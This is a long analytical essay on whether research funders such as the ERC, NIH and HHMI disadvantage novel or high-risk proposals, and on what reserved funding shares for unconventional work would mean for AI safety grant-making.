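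Haste may explain part of the ERC's penalty for novel records, but it can't explain all of it. In the first stage, each panel judged between 100 and 200 short proposals with the applicants' CVs, so members could easily have relied on citation counts and journal prestige. Both work against novel papers, which take longer to attract citations and tend to appear in less prestigious journals. In the second stage, panels had full proposals and reports from outside experts, yet the penalty was about as large. The estimates imply that a novel record would cut a 20% chance of passing the first stage to about 16%, and a 50% chance of passing the second to about 45%.

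Panels were also free to interpret their instructions. One member told an interviewer not to be fooled by the talk of high risk and high gain, adding "do not forget the feasibility aspects". Franzoni and Veugelers suspect that more innovative proposals lost out because they competed in the same programme as excellent but less innovative ones. The council's mission statement has since shifted its emphasis from high-risk research to excellence in general.

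Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied to the study in Science|Business, a research policy news outlet. She pointed out that unusual combinations of cited journals reflect only one kind of novelty, that the difference in success rates was small, and that many applicants with novel records won grants. She thought part of the problem was that proposals spanning several fields fared slightly worse, which the council was trying to correct. But she accepted that judging feasibility was counterproductive for high-risk projects, and said the council had dropped that criterion from the first stage.

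Leptin added that senior applicants and those at top institutions showed no such difference. The published version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), finds the penalty especially among early-career applicants and those outside top institutions. But in the 2022 version, the estimated penalty was only slightly smaller for senior applicants than for early-career ones, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

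### Renewing grants that took risks

A researcher who wins a grant for an unusual project usually has to ask for more money a few years later. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied this stage using 103,164 funding periods of the R01, NIH's main grant for independent investigators, between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45.2% of them. They looked for signs of risk in the papers each grant had produced, then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

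| Sign of risk in the grant's papers | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|
| Later papers cite the work but not the research it built on | 11.1 percentage points lower |
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Combinations of topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Combinations of topics that no other grant holder in the same review area had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

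These comparisons adjust for differences in the investigators, their institutions and the grants. The penalty for changing topic was much the same when the original proposal had announced the change. In those cases, NIH had agreed to fund a new direction and was then less likely to continue funding it.

Novel grants, those whose papers combined terms that had first appeared together within the previous three years, were more likely to win renewal, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that even a cautious agency has to show that it funds new ideas, and may prefer new ideas that are safe.

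The renewal study can't distinguish investigators who applied for renewal and failed from those who never applied, although the overall figures suggest that most did apply. It leaves out grants with no publications, which probably include many outright failures. It also infers risk from results. If a grant produced one very poorly cited paper, the investigator may have taken a gamble or may have done that piece of work badly, and a panel would be right to hold bad work against the applicant. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as correlations and do not claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates.

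NIH's record on new ideas also depends on how it is measured. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) dated the main idea in biomedical papers and found that NIH was most likely to have supported work on ideas seven to ten years old. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) note that this pattern was absent in the 1990s and interpret its later appearance as a sign of growing caution.

Several funders seem to have disadvantaged unusual work, but at different stages and by different measures. Individual reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed no penalty, and NIH rewarded novelty at renewal. Franzoni and Veugelers' conclusion that the research "consistently" shows a disadvantage for work with the features of breakthroughs is therefore too strong.

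### Who applies, and what they propose

Review can also discourage unconventional proposals before anyone submits them, though researchers whose earlier work was novel don't seem to avoid applying. At the ERC, 1.01% of applicants' earlier papers were in the top 1% for novelty, almost exactly the world average. At SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for collaborative and breakthrough research, scientists inclined towards novel work were more likely than others to apply but less likely to win.

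Researchers may still tone down what they propose. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. Some said they would be more ambitious, and some said they would test hypotheses that others expected to fail. But their answers did not commit them to doing so, and they may not be typical, since all had sought money from an unusual funder.

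Rejection may make researchers more cautious too. Veugelers and colleagues found that early-career applicants who reached the ERC's second stage and then failed published highly novel work less often than before, while successful applicants roughly maintained their earlier level. They tentatively suggest that the unsuccessful applicants had learned that novelty did not help them win grants and were preparing safer applications. If so, a funder that looks only at the proposals it receives will underestimate how much its review process discourages unconventional work.

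### Whether the penalty is a mistake

Reviewers would be right to mark novel proposals down if those proposals were usually worse. The evidence from published research is mixed. Foster and colleagues (2015) found that work on previously unexplored chemical relationships was more likely both to have a high impact and to fail, and that the expected reward for a scientist was small. Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact they had. But Wang and colleagues (2017), whose measure the ERC study used, found that novel papers attracted more citations on average.

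All three studies covered only published papers. They leave out novel projects that produced nothing, which makes novel work look better than it is. They also leave out promising projects that no one would fund, which may make novel work look worse.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also tested whether panels hold risky projects to a higher standard than safe ones, in which case the risky projects that get through should do better afterwards. They counted how often patents cited the papers from renewed grants, and the riskier grants did better on all four measures. But the result for one measure, the gap between the most and least cited papers, reversed once they allowed for how productive the earlier grant had been. Similarly, interdisciplinary teams in Britain were less likely to win money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council but tended to be more successful when they did.

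This is suggestive, but it compares the average successful project in each group. A funder deciding whether to relax its standards needs to know about the projects it only just rejected. A few very successful projects could raise the average for risky grants even if the risky projects that narrowly missed funding were poor.

At NIH, the penalty for risk tended to be larger for new investigators and in novel areas of research, where it is hardest to justify. Reviewers have little to go on in both cases, so a funder would learn more from a trial grant there than from a grant to a well-known researcher in a settled field. However, this evidence does not show how many rejected novel proposals would have succeeded. Franzoni and Veugelers accept that many novel proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough, and that nobody yet knows whether a more open process would fund more of the proposals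 that do.

### What carries over to AI safety

All the studies described here concern general science or medicine, and AI safety funders make decisions in several ways. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which used a panel for its final assessment, is the closest match to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Its panel could also have favoured uncontroversial proposals after discussion, but the institute does not publish the scores needed to check this.

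If Lane and colleagues are right, a low first score from the ARM Fund's lead manager will lower enthusiasts' scores by more than a high one will raise sceptics' scores. Having reviewers give their first scores independently would remove this effect.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call had no scoring panel, but its 300-word first stage resembles the Harvard experiment, in which evaluators read short descriptions and gave low scores to highly novel ideas. Avoiding a panel doesn't guarantee that a funder will support risky work either. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors award small grants for high-risk research without outside review. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the programme was very successful at producing transformative science, yet the directors routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

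Any of this would be difficult to measure in AI safety, because the field has no equivalent of Medical Subject Headings and is young enough that many combinations of topics are new without being unconventional. A funder could instead record which proposals fall outside the research areas it listed, or ask someone who isn't scoring the proposals to judge how far each one departs from current work. Neither method would count people who didn't apply because of Coefficient Giving's high bar for new research agendas.

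The small number of proposals is a bigger obstacle. A simple comparison would need about 6,400 novel proposals and as many conventional ones to reliably detect a two-percentage-point fall from a 21.4% success rate. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from a pool of over 100. A small funder could therefore miss a penalty for novelty as large as the one at the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

An experiment like Harvard's would need far fewer proposals, because many people would score each idea. Several AI safety funders could pool 150 short ideas, assign them to evaluators at random and compare the scores of conventional and unconventional ones. Finding 142 qualified evaluators would be hard in such a small field, but fewer evaluators could each score more ideas. The funders could also have some evaluators meet afterwards and score the ideas again, to learn whether discussion lowers the scores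 of unconventional ideas further.

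## Biomedical programmes reserved for high-risk research

A funder that thinks its reviewers turn away too much unconventional work can change how they review, or it can set money aside for high-risk research and review those proposals separately. NIH has mainly done the second, as Stephan and Franzoni point out. It runs four awards under the name High-Risk, High-Reward Research. Most of the money comes from the Common Fund, a central budget for research that concerns the agency as a whole. The first award, the Pioneer, began in 2004 amid concerns that ordinary NIH review had become too conservative. Evaluators have since compared some of the awards' results with those of ordinary grants.

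### Who can apply and what reviewers look for

The table shows the terms of the calls NIH published in June 2026. The deadlines passed in August and September, panels will review the applications in March 2027, and the earliest projects can start that July. Direct costs are the costs of the research itself, without the institution's overheads.

| Award and first year | Who can apply | What reviewers emphasise | Direct costs per year | Plans for 2027 |
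|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer (2004) | One researcher at any career stage, moving in a new direction | Importance and novelty of the project, past innovation, change of direction | $700,000 | 7 awards, $8 million |
| New Innovator (2007) | One researcher within 10 years of finishing training, with no major NIH grant so far | Creativity of the applicant, novelty of the approach, possible impact | Up to $475,000 | 30 awards, $23 million |
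| Transformative Research (2009) | Individuals or teams at any career stage | Strength of the underlying idea, novelty, possible impact | No limit | 7 awards, $8 million |
| Early Independence (2011) | One researcher who wants to skip postdoctoral training | Qualities of the applicant, support from the host institution | Up to $350,000 | 10 awards, $5.7 million |

Three of the awards depend heavily on the applicant, and only the Transformative award is mainly about the project. For the Pioneer award, NIH (2026) asks for an essay and three letters of reference. Applicants must give evidence of past innovation and show that the project is not an extension of their current work. Winners must spend at least 51% of their research time on the project for the first three years. The New Innovator award is for early-career researchers who, NIH (2026) explains, may have exceptionally innovative ideas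 but lack the data to do well in ordinary review. For the Early Independence award, NIH (2026) accepts only two applications per institution, and the institution must guarantee the applicant an independent research position.

None of the four programmes requires preliminary data, meaning early results that suggest a method will work. Reviewers of ordinary NIH applications scored the strength of such results until 2006, and many scientists believe the results still influence the overall score. Stephan and Franzoni recall the saying "No crystal, no grant" from when one NIH institute was assessing proposals on protein structure. Pioneer applicants don't need a detailed research plan either, because NIH expects the plan to change during the grant. For the Transformative award, NIH (2026) discourages both detailed experimental plans and substantial preliminary data. Applicants instead explain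 the reasoning behind the project, its main risks and what they would do if the first approach failed.

These instructions aren't entirely consistent. Reviewers evaluate any preliminary data that a Transformative applicant includes, so applicants with encouraging results have a reason to mention them. Reviewers also have to judge whether the sample is large enough and the approach achievable, although NIH has told applicants to leave out the detailed plan. A cautious reviewer could use either question to mark down a risky project. Another criterion, whether the team is likely to complete the project or show conclusively that it can't be done, suits high-risk research better because a project can meet it even if its main idea turns out to be wrong.

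### The order of review and the end of anonymity

Review for the Transformative award has three phases. A panel of scientists with broad expertise first reads a short statement of each project's importance, novelty and rationale, and picks the proposals with the most potential to transform a field. Specialists then write critiques of those proposals. Finally, the panel reads the proposals and critiques, decides which proposals to discuss, and scores them at a meeting.

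The Early Independence award reverses the order. Three specialists score each application first, and a broad panel then considers their scores and comments when choosing which applications to discuss. For the Pioneer award, outside experts interview the strongest candidates.

Having generalists choose first could help unconventional work, because a specialist who thinks an idea is misguided can't block it at the start. But generalists may be impressed by an idea that specialists know has already failed, or they may reject a good proposal because its short statement didn't explain enough. The first phase resembles Coefficient Giving's 300-word expression of interest, although the Transformative panel has explicit instructions to look for transformative potential.

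Until recently, NIH also anonymised review for the Transformative award. Its *Concept Clearance of Common Fund High-Risk, High-Reward Research Program NOFOs*, a planning document from 2025, announced the end of this practice. NIH's reason was that its new framework for grant review already gives less weight to the investigator and the institution. Under the 2026 call, reviewers consider the investigators' training and expertise when deciding the overall score, but don't score these factors separately.

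This is probably weaker protection than anonymity, because a reviewer who knows an applicant's reputation can't easily set it aside. Reputation may count for more here than on an ordinary grant, since the reviewer has no detailed plan and little data to go on. According to NIH's 2019 page *ACD Working Group on High-Risk, High-Reward Programs*, most successful applicants for these awards were white men, and most came from well-resourced, research-intensive institutions.

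Having a separate programme didn't protect the Early Independence award from the kind of disruption that affected NIH's other grants. NIH had planned 13 awards for 2026, but announced on the award's *Funding Opportunity* page that the call would not go forward, because of administrative changes and delays in approvals. The award remained active, and NIH opened a new call in August 2026. Applicants must be close to the end of their training, so some who would have applied in the missed year may now be too late.

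### How much of NIH's budget the awards receive

In November 2025, NIH (2025) announced 56 new awards worth about $179.1 million over five years, or an average of about $36 million a year. They comprised 29 New Innovator, 13 Early Independence, eight Pioneer and six Transformative awards. NIH chooses new winners every year, so at any time it is paying for about five years' worth of them. If each year's winners cost as much as those of 2025, the programme would spend about $179 million a year.

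NIH awarded $36.58 billion in research grants in the 2025 financial year, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. The four awards would therefore receive about 0.49% of the grant budget. The 2027 calls suggest a slightly higher share. They total $44.7 million for about 54 awards, which seems to cover only the first year of each. Five such groups would cost about $224 million a year, or 0.61%. Half of one per cent is a reasonable estimate, but it is based on announced and planned awards, not on NIH's recorded annual spending.

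The figure is much smaller for new awards alone. The Common Fund budgeted about $60 million for these in 2026, or 0.16% of the grant total. This excludes continuing payments to people who won in earlier years.

The often-quoted figure of 0.15% of NIH's budget for outside research is Stephan and Franzoni's 2023 calculation for the Pioneer award alone, though it has since been applied to all four awards. Their numbers also don't quite fit together. With seven Pioneer awards a year, each lasting five years, 35 run at once. At the costs they assume, these total $37.24 million a year, or 0.11% of the $34.4 billion they use for that budget. The 0.15% fits the 49 simultaneous awards they mention, but NIH would reach that number only if each award lasted seven years.

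NIH also offers an exploratory grant, the R21, of up to $275,000 over two years. Including it would raise the share. But Stephan and Franzoni doubt that it encourages much risk-taking, because it is small and short and many researchers use it to prepare an application for an ordinary grant.

Grants reserved for high-risk research are still hard to win. Between 2017 and 2021, only 4.9% of applicants won a Pioneer award. Even in 2025, when NIH's success rate was the lowest in 30 years, 17% of research-grant applicants received an award, according to AAU. (NIH's 13.0% success rate for that year counts applications, and one person can submit several.) Stephan and Franzoni report concern that such low odds discourage people from applying, which would give researchers another reason to tone down their ideas for ordinary review.

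### What the Pioneer and Transformative awards produced

Common Fund support for the Pioneer award was due to shrink after 2013, and NIH wanted to know whether the award was effective before asking its institutes to share the cost. It commissioned an evaluation from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the US government. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) covered the first 35 winners, who received their awards from 2004 to 2006. Each got $500,000 a year in direct costs for five years. The evaluators counted publications and citations to the end of 2011. They also had 94 experts rate the impact and innovativeness of sets of five leading papers from the Pioneers and from two of the study's comparison groups.

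| Comparison group | How the Pioneers did on impact | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| 35 holders of ordinary R01 grants, with similar backgrounds and fields | As well or better | Pioneers had more money and more freedom |
| 30 random sets of R01 grants, each costing as much as all the Pioneer awards | As well or better | Researchers, fields and the terms of the grants |
| 39 investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute | As well or worse | Howard Hughes investigators had more money |
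| 30 Pioneer finalists who did not win | As well or better | Later funding and possibly field |

The random sets of ordinary grants are the most useful comparison for a funder, because they hold the budget constant. For the cost of the Pioneer awards, NIH could have made two to three times as many ordinary grants. Those grants would probably have produced more publications, but the Pioneers' work did at least as well on citations and journal standing.

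This doesn't show that the award made the research better, because NIH chose the Pioneers for their exceptional creativity and they might have done just as well with ordinary grants. Comparing them with R01 holders who had similar records reduces this problem, but the Pioneers had more money than that group. The finalists are a fairer comparison because they had also proposed bold ideas and looked similar to the winners beforehand. But the interviewers may have had good reasons for preferring the winners that don't appear in a publication record. NIH would have had to choose winners from the finalists at random to isolate the effect of the award.

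Average results also can't show whether the Pioneers took more risks. Suppose ten safe projects receive 20 citations each, while one of ten risky projects receives 200 and the other nine receive none. Both groups average 20. A programme for high-risk research should produce more failures than ordinary grants, so an evaluation should report how widely the results vary and how many projects fail.

The same institute later evaluated the Transformative award. In *Evaluation of the Research Outputs from the 2010-2012 NIH Transformative Research Awards*, Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2021) compared three years of winners with holders of Pioneer and R01 grants. They surveyed the researchers, asked senior scientists to assess the work, and analysed publications and citations.

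The Transformative awards led to more publications and citations than R01 grants, after adjusting for the length and cost of each grant, the field, and whether it had one lead investigator or several. This is better evidence than an unadjusted comparison because it accounts for differences in grant size, but it can't account for how promising the ideas or the researchers were to begin with. In the surveys, the Transformative projects also appeared to have more potential to change a field than the R01 projects, but Tinkle and colleagues warn that too few people took part for firm conclusions.

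Transformative awards received fewer citations per award than Pioneer awards but more per publication, and the surveys showed no significant difference between the two in their potential to transform a field. Senior scientists described transformative research in very different ways. Tinkle and colleagues suggest that NIH define it more specifically in its calls and review criteria. They found transformative research in all three groups, to differing degrees, and suggest that NIH consider whether to emphasise transformative potential in every kind of grant.

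Another problem was that the evaluation followed each award only until one year after the project ended, while Tinkle and colleagues think it can take a decade or more to recognise transformative research. It could take even longer in AI safety, because researchers cannot fully test some methods on present systems.

NIH has described the results more confidently than the evidence allows. On its 2019 page about the working group, NIH claims that the Pioneer and New Innovator awards "show enhanced productivity over traditional R01 grants". The average Pioneer awardee may have outperformed the average R01 holder, but R01 grants with the same total cost produced more publications than the Pioneer awards. Stephan and Franzoni see no clear evidence that the high-risk awards have led to riskier research, and suspect that they haven't, because the programme is such a small part of NIH's funding.

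### The Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, gives its investigators longer grants than NIH normally does and doesn't demand early results. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators with a matched sample of scientists who had NIH grants. According to Stephan and Franzoni's summary, the HHMI investigators used more novel keywords in their papers and produced more hits and more flops.

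This is better evidence of risk-taking than a high average would be. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, one would expect more hits and fewer flops. But HHMI may have picked scientists who already liked to take risks and might have taken the same risks with NIH money. Matching scientists on their past work can't rule this out, because two scientists with similar records may have different plans. Stephan and Franzoni conclude that the cause could be how HHMI selects people, the length of its grants, its patience about results, or something else.

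A funder that wants to copy HHMI needs to know whether HHMI's results come from how it selects researchers or from its long grants. If selection explains the results, the funder could choose bolder people and keep its usual terms. If the long grants explain them, reserving money for unconventional proposals but paying it out in one-year grants would achieve much less, because researchers would still need quick results to win their next grant.

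The Pioneer award copies some of HHMI's terms. Winners get five years of support and unusual freedom to change direction, but they can't renew the award. NIH lets them spend less time on the project in the fourth and fifth years so they can move to other sources of support. Many presumably return to ordinary NIH review, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH was less likely to renew ordinary grants that had funded risky research. Winners who expect to face that review in five years have some reason to be careful from the start.

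### A second look at 120 rejected proposals

All these evaluations looked at funded research. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) suspected that high-risk research was underfunded, so it looked at proposals that NIH had rejected for the Transformative award. In the preceding years, the award had received about 150 to 300 proposals a year and funded eight to 12. If good high-risk projects were going without money, some of them should have been among the rejected proposals.

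Coefficient Giving's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* reports that NIH agreed to email the unsuccessful 2016 applicants to tell them they could send their proposals to Open Philanthropy. Applicants resubmitted their original proposals, along with any comments from NIH's reviewers. In under three weeks, Open Philanthropy received 120 proposals, more than half of all the applications NIH had received for the award that year.

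A core team of four reviewed the proposals, with some help from two colleagues. In the first stage, each member of the team read all 120 abstracts and recorded a level of interest. The team then discussed the proposals for about nine hours and eliminated around 40%, leaving 73.

In the second stage, Open Philanthropy randomly assigned each of the 73 proposals to one reviewer, and most to a second. Each written evaluation typically took three to four hours. After another 18 hours of discussion, the team chose about 20 proposals to present to the people who decided on grants. It also showed them some proposals it had rejected, so they could check its judgement.

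In the third stage, the team asked outside experts to review some of the remaining proposals, made rough calculations of possible impact, and sometimes contacted the applicants with questions. This reduced ten finalists to four. All four then went through Open Philanthropy's standard investigation and received grants, for a total of $10,800,544:

- $6,421,402 to Arizona State University for a trial in dogs of a vaccine meant to prevent many kinds of cancer
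- $2,054,142 to the University of Notre Dame for a method of sequencing proteins with nanopores, which are tiny holes that molecules pass through
- $1,500,000 to Rockefeller University for research on viral proteins that mimic histones, the proteins that package DNA
- $825,000 to the University of California, San Francisco for research on regenerative organ surgery

The whole exercise took about 360 days. The team spent a fifth of that on the call and its own review, and the rest on outside reviews and investigating the likely grants.

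Open Philanthropy found very little correlation between its ratings and NIH's. NIH had rejected some of the 120 proposals after its first phase and sent the rest to a second, where specialists wrote critiques. If the two funders had agreed about which proposals were promising, the share that had reached NIH's second phase should have risen as Open Philanthropy narrowed its list. It was 44% among the 73 proposals that passed Open Philanthropy's first stage and 40% among its final 15.

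But NIH had already removed its 12 winners from the pool, and agreement is harder to detect without the proposals that one side liked best. After making its own choices, the team rated the winners' public abstracts without seeing the authors' names or colleagues' opinions.

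## Reserving a fixed share of AI safety funding for unconventional proposals

NIH puts less than 1% of its grant money into awards for high-risk research. Before reading any applications, an AI safety funder could reserve a share of its budget, say a tenth, for unconventional proposals. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call instead set a high bar for entirely new research agendas. Some people in the field want funders to take more chances on unconventional work. Grant-makers have replied that they already fund more of it than critics realise, and that they have good reasons for many of their rejections.

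### The case for committing money in advance

Suppose a funder believes that 10% of its money should go to unconventional work, but compares proposals one at a time. Each time, the conventional proposal has early results and a clear plan, so the funder chooses it. After 50 such decisions, the funder has spent nothing on unconventional work, although it never decided to exclude it. Franzoni and Veugelers note that panels generally work like this and don't consider how much bold research they want overall. Panel members may also focus on what could go wrong because they fear that a programme with modest results will lose future support. Reserving a share in advance fixes the amount for unconventional work before anyone compares proposals.

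A reserved share also changes which proposals compete with each other. Franzoni and Veugelers cite forthcoming work in which reviewers gave a proposal's methods roughly twice as much weight as its potential impact. Suppose a conventional proposal scores 8 out of 10 for methods and 5 for impact, while an unconventional one scores 4 and 9. The conventional proposal wins by 7.0 to 5.7 if methods count double, but loses by 7.3 to 6.0 if impact does. If each kind has its own budget and competes in what Franzoni and Veugelers call "separate leagues", the funder doesn't have to find one weighting that suits both.

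A separate budget doesn't guarantee that the money goes to novel work. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study by Lanoë (2019) of French programmes meant for new areas of research. Researchers with a history of novel work were more likely than others to apply, but no more likely to get funding.

The third argument is that a reserved share protects the field against one funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation and its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, provide a large share of philanthropic money for AI safety. It also admits that the organisation was slow to recognise how far advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety research. When a funder that large undervalues a line of work, much of the field goes without money for it.

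A reserved share is a good hedge only if the people who control it have different views from the staff who choose the funder's other grants. If the same staff choose both, they will probably bring the same blind spots to both. Coefficient Giving's remedy is to have more independent funders. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting technical work before Coefficient Giving expanded its own.

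### AE Studio's argument for neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also works on brain–computer interfaces, argued for much broader alignment research in *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* (December 2023). It said the field is still at an early stage and has explored only a small part of the plausible ideas. The leading agendas may be only the best of those explored so far, in which case more work on them won't reveal the better ones. The post's ten suggestions include copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, training AI on signals read directly from people's brains, and lobbying governments to pay for alignment research.

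A footnote supports this with a simple model. If each of *n* neglected approaches has an independent probability *p* of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 100 approaches at 1% each, the chance is about 63%. With 1,000, it is over 99%.

AE Studio acknowledges that it assumes independence for simplicity, but the result depends heavily on this. Suppose all 100 approaches draw on the human brain, and there is a 10% chance that the brain is a useful guide to making AI safe. If it is, each approach has a 10% chance of being crucial, and if it isn't, none of them is. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls from 63% to about 10%. Ten approaches with unrelated assumptions and a 1% chance each would do almost as well. A funder should therefore care more about how different its unconventional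 grants are from one another than about how many it makes.

AE Studio then surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of them recruited through the online forum LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio later reported that fewer than one in ten believed today's methods would solve the core problem in time.

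Survey respondents wanted the field to try more things, which Berg and colleagues see as support for neglected approaches. But they were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, the category where Berg and colleagues would put their own neglected approaches. They preferred evaluations, which test what models can do, and interpretability, which studies how models work internally. Reviewers drawn from this group would probably reject many unconventional proposals, so reserving a share of funding for such proposals would change which ones get funded. The survey can't show whether those funding decisions would be better. Its respondents were also volunteers, and AE Studio has an interest in the conclusion.

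Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AE Studio's agenda. AE Studio's publications include work on "self-other overlap", which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways to make it less likely to deceive. AE Studio says it funded this research itself, so this example doesn't show whether ordinary funders would have rejected the work.

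### Replies from grant-makers and other sceptics

The AI safety researcher Dan Braun complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving replied that, by a rough count, the organisation had made about $40 million in grants over the previous year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. The grant-maker said this was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a year. It is also about what Coefficient Giving had expected to spend on its entire 2025 call.

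The grant-maker didn't claim that $40 million was enough, or that the figure settled whether funders discourage ambition. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for one established grantee, Redwood Research. That is about $35 million a year, nearly as much as the whole group of mathematical projects received. The count included only people who knew the existing alignment literature very well, so it shows little about how outsiders with unfamiliar ideas fare.

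Money may not be the main obstacle either. Braun expects that one researcher he admires could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious work at an AI company. A reserved share would not close that gap. Braun later said he wasn't claiming grant-makers could easily fix the problem, since projects without short-term milestones are hard to fund in any field.

Other grant-makers have defended their rejections. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* records an exchange from about 2023, when Nonlinear, a charity, was setting up a network of more than 50 funders. Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, said that a substantial fraction of the applications she saw rejected seemed harmful in expectation, not just poor value. Caleb Parikh, who ran the grant-maker EA Funds, thought many of the projects existing funders passed over were harmful in the funders'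 judgement or had little upside. If so, a funder with a quota to fill would sometimes pay for projects that weren't worth having even if they succeeded.

This is a serious objection to a rigid quota, but it relies on Zabel and Parikh's own judgement, and a reserved share is meant to hedge against errors in such judgement. Kat Woods of Nonlinear replied that large funders will often be wrong because the field gives them so little feedback. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated applications for EA Funds, added that some applications below the bar at the time would have received grants a year earlier and were clearly worth funding. Nobody in the exchange produced data, but a funder could get some by asking outsiders to reread a sample of its rejected applications, as Open Philanthropy did with applications rejected by the NIH.

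Funders can also only choose among the proposals they receive. Akash, who compiled the transcript, recalled an earlier programme that had supported good projects whose leaders would never have thought to apply. He suspected that funders lost more by failing to look for such people than by setting their standards too high. Announcing a reserved share might encourage some of them to apply, but grant-makers could find others by looking for them.

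Hiring a grant-maker who wants to prioritise unconventional proposals may be a good alternative to a quota. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a post by a member of Coefficient Giving's technical team, tells potential recruits that someone who wants to prioritise an area has a good chance of getting a lot of work started there. But the commitment could end when that person leaves, whereas a published quota would remain.

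### An illustrative model of the best share

Nobody has measured the returns to conventional and unconventional AI safety research, so the following model is only an illustration. Let the total budget be 1 and the share for unconventional work be *s*. Assume that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so four times the money produces twice the value. The total value *V* is:

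*V* = *a*√(1 − *s*) + *b*√*s*

Here *a* is the value that conventional work would produce with the whole budget, and *b* is the value that unconventional work would produce with it. The best split is the one where an extra dollar adds the same value to either kind, which happens when *a*/√(1 − *s*) = *b*/√*s*. Solving for *s* gives the best share:

*s* = *b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

The table compares a 10% share with no share at all. Losses are percentages of the value that the best share would produce.

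| *b* compared with *a* | Best share | Loss with a 10% share | Loss with no share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| One third | 10% | None | 5% |
| Half | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| Equal | 50% | 11% | 29% |

A 10% share does better than none whenever *b* is more than about a sixth of *a*, and loses little when *b* is smaller. A funder who is unsure about *b* can use its average. If unconventional work is equally likely to be as valuable as conventional work or worth nothing, *b* averages half of *a* and the best share is 20%.

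These results depend mostly on the assumption that value grows with the square root of money, which makes the first few dollars spent on unconventional work extremely valuable, so the best share is never zero. If value instead grew with money to the power of 0.8, returns would diminish more slowly, and the best share with *b* at half of *a* would be 3%. A 10% share would then be slightly worse than none. If returns didn't diminish at all, the funder should spend everything on whichever kind of work was better.

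The square root also implies that good unconventional proposals never run out. Suppose *b* is half of *a*, but there are only enough good unconventional proposals to use 5% of the budget, and further unconventional grants produce nothing. The funder does best by spending 5% on those proposals and the rest on conventional work. Compared with that split, a compulsory 10% share would reduce the total value by 2.4% and a 20% share by 7.4%, almost as much as the 8% lost by funding no unconventional work. If the surplus grants did harm, the losses would be greater.

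The budget in the model is best understood as the whole field's. Suppose the field spends $100 million and should spend $20 million of it on unconventional work. If a funder has $60 million and its peers already spend $12 million on such work, it should add $8 million, or about 13% of its own budget. If a funder has $10 million and its peers spend only $5 million on unconventional work, it should spend its whole budget on unconventional proposals. The Foresight Institute has offered a grant specifically for underexplored approaches to AI safety.

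### How AI timelines affect the share

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of when very advanced AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, research that takes ten years to pay off may be useless. Suppose unconventional work would be worth half as much as conventional work given enough time, but has a 50% chance of producing results too late. Then *b* falls to a quarter of *a*, and the best share drops from 20% to about 6%.

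Short timelines can reduce the value of conventional work too. If conventional projects also had a 50% chance of finishing too late, both values would halve and the best share would still be 20%. Timelines therefore change the best share only if they reduce the value of one kind of research more than the other.

*Let's Fund Weird AI Safety Projects*, a LessWrong post from 2026, argues that short timelines favour unconventional work. It starts from the view that most current safety work is useless. Strange projects may be useless too, but their results vary more, so they have a better chance of a very large success. The post acknowledges that they could also go very badly, but argues that there is little to lose because extinction is already the default outcome.

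That reply works only for someone who thinks survival is very unlikely. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving, a badly chosen project could reduce it to 25%. One commenter also pointed out that humanity might survive mainly because AI turned out to be easier to align or regulate than expected, and that drastic projects could do damage in those circumstances. The post offers its projects as illustrations and does not claim that they are practical.

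Unconventional research isn't always slow. Training AI on brain signals may have to wait for better hardware, but researchers can test self-other overlap on existing models. A funder worried about timelines could ask every applicant when the results would be usable and mark down slow projects, whether conventional or not. Most respondents to a 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues didn't expect human-level AI within five years, though expectations may have changed since. Berg and colleagues suggested funding some faster agendas so that some research would be ready if human-level AI came sooner.

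### Fixed, minimum and flexible shares

A funder with a fixed share spends exactly that share of its budget on unconventional proposals. With a minimum share, it can spend more if unconventional proposals also win money from the main budget. With a flexible share, it sets a target that staff can fall short of if the proposals are weak.

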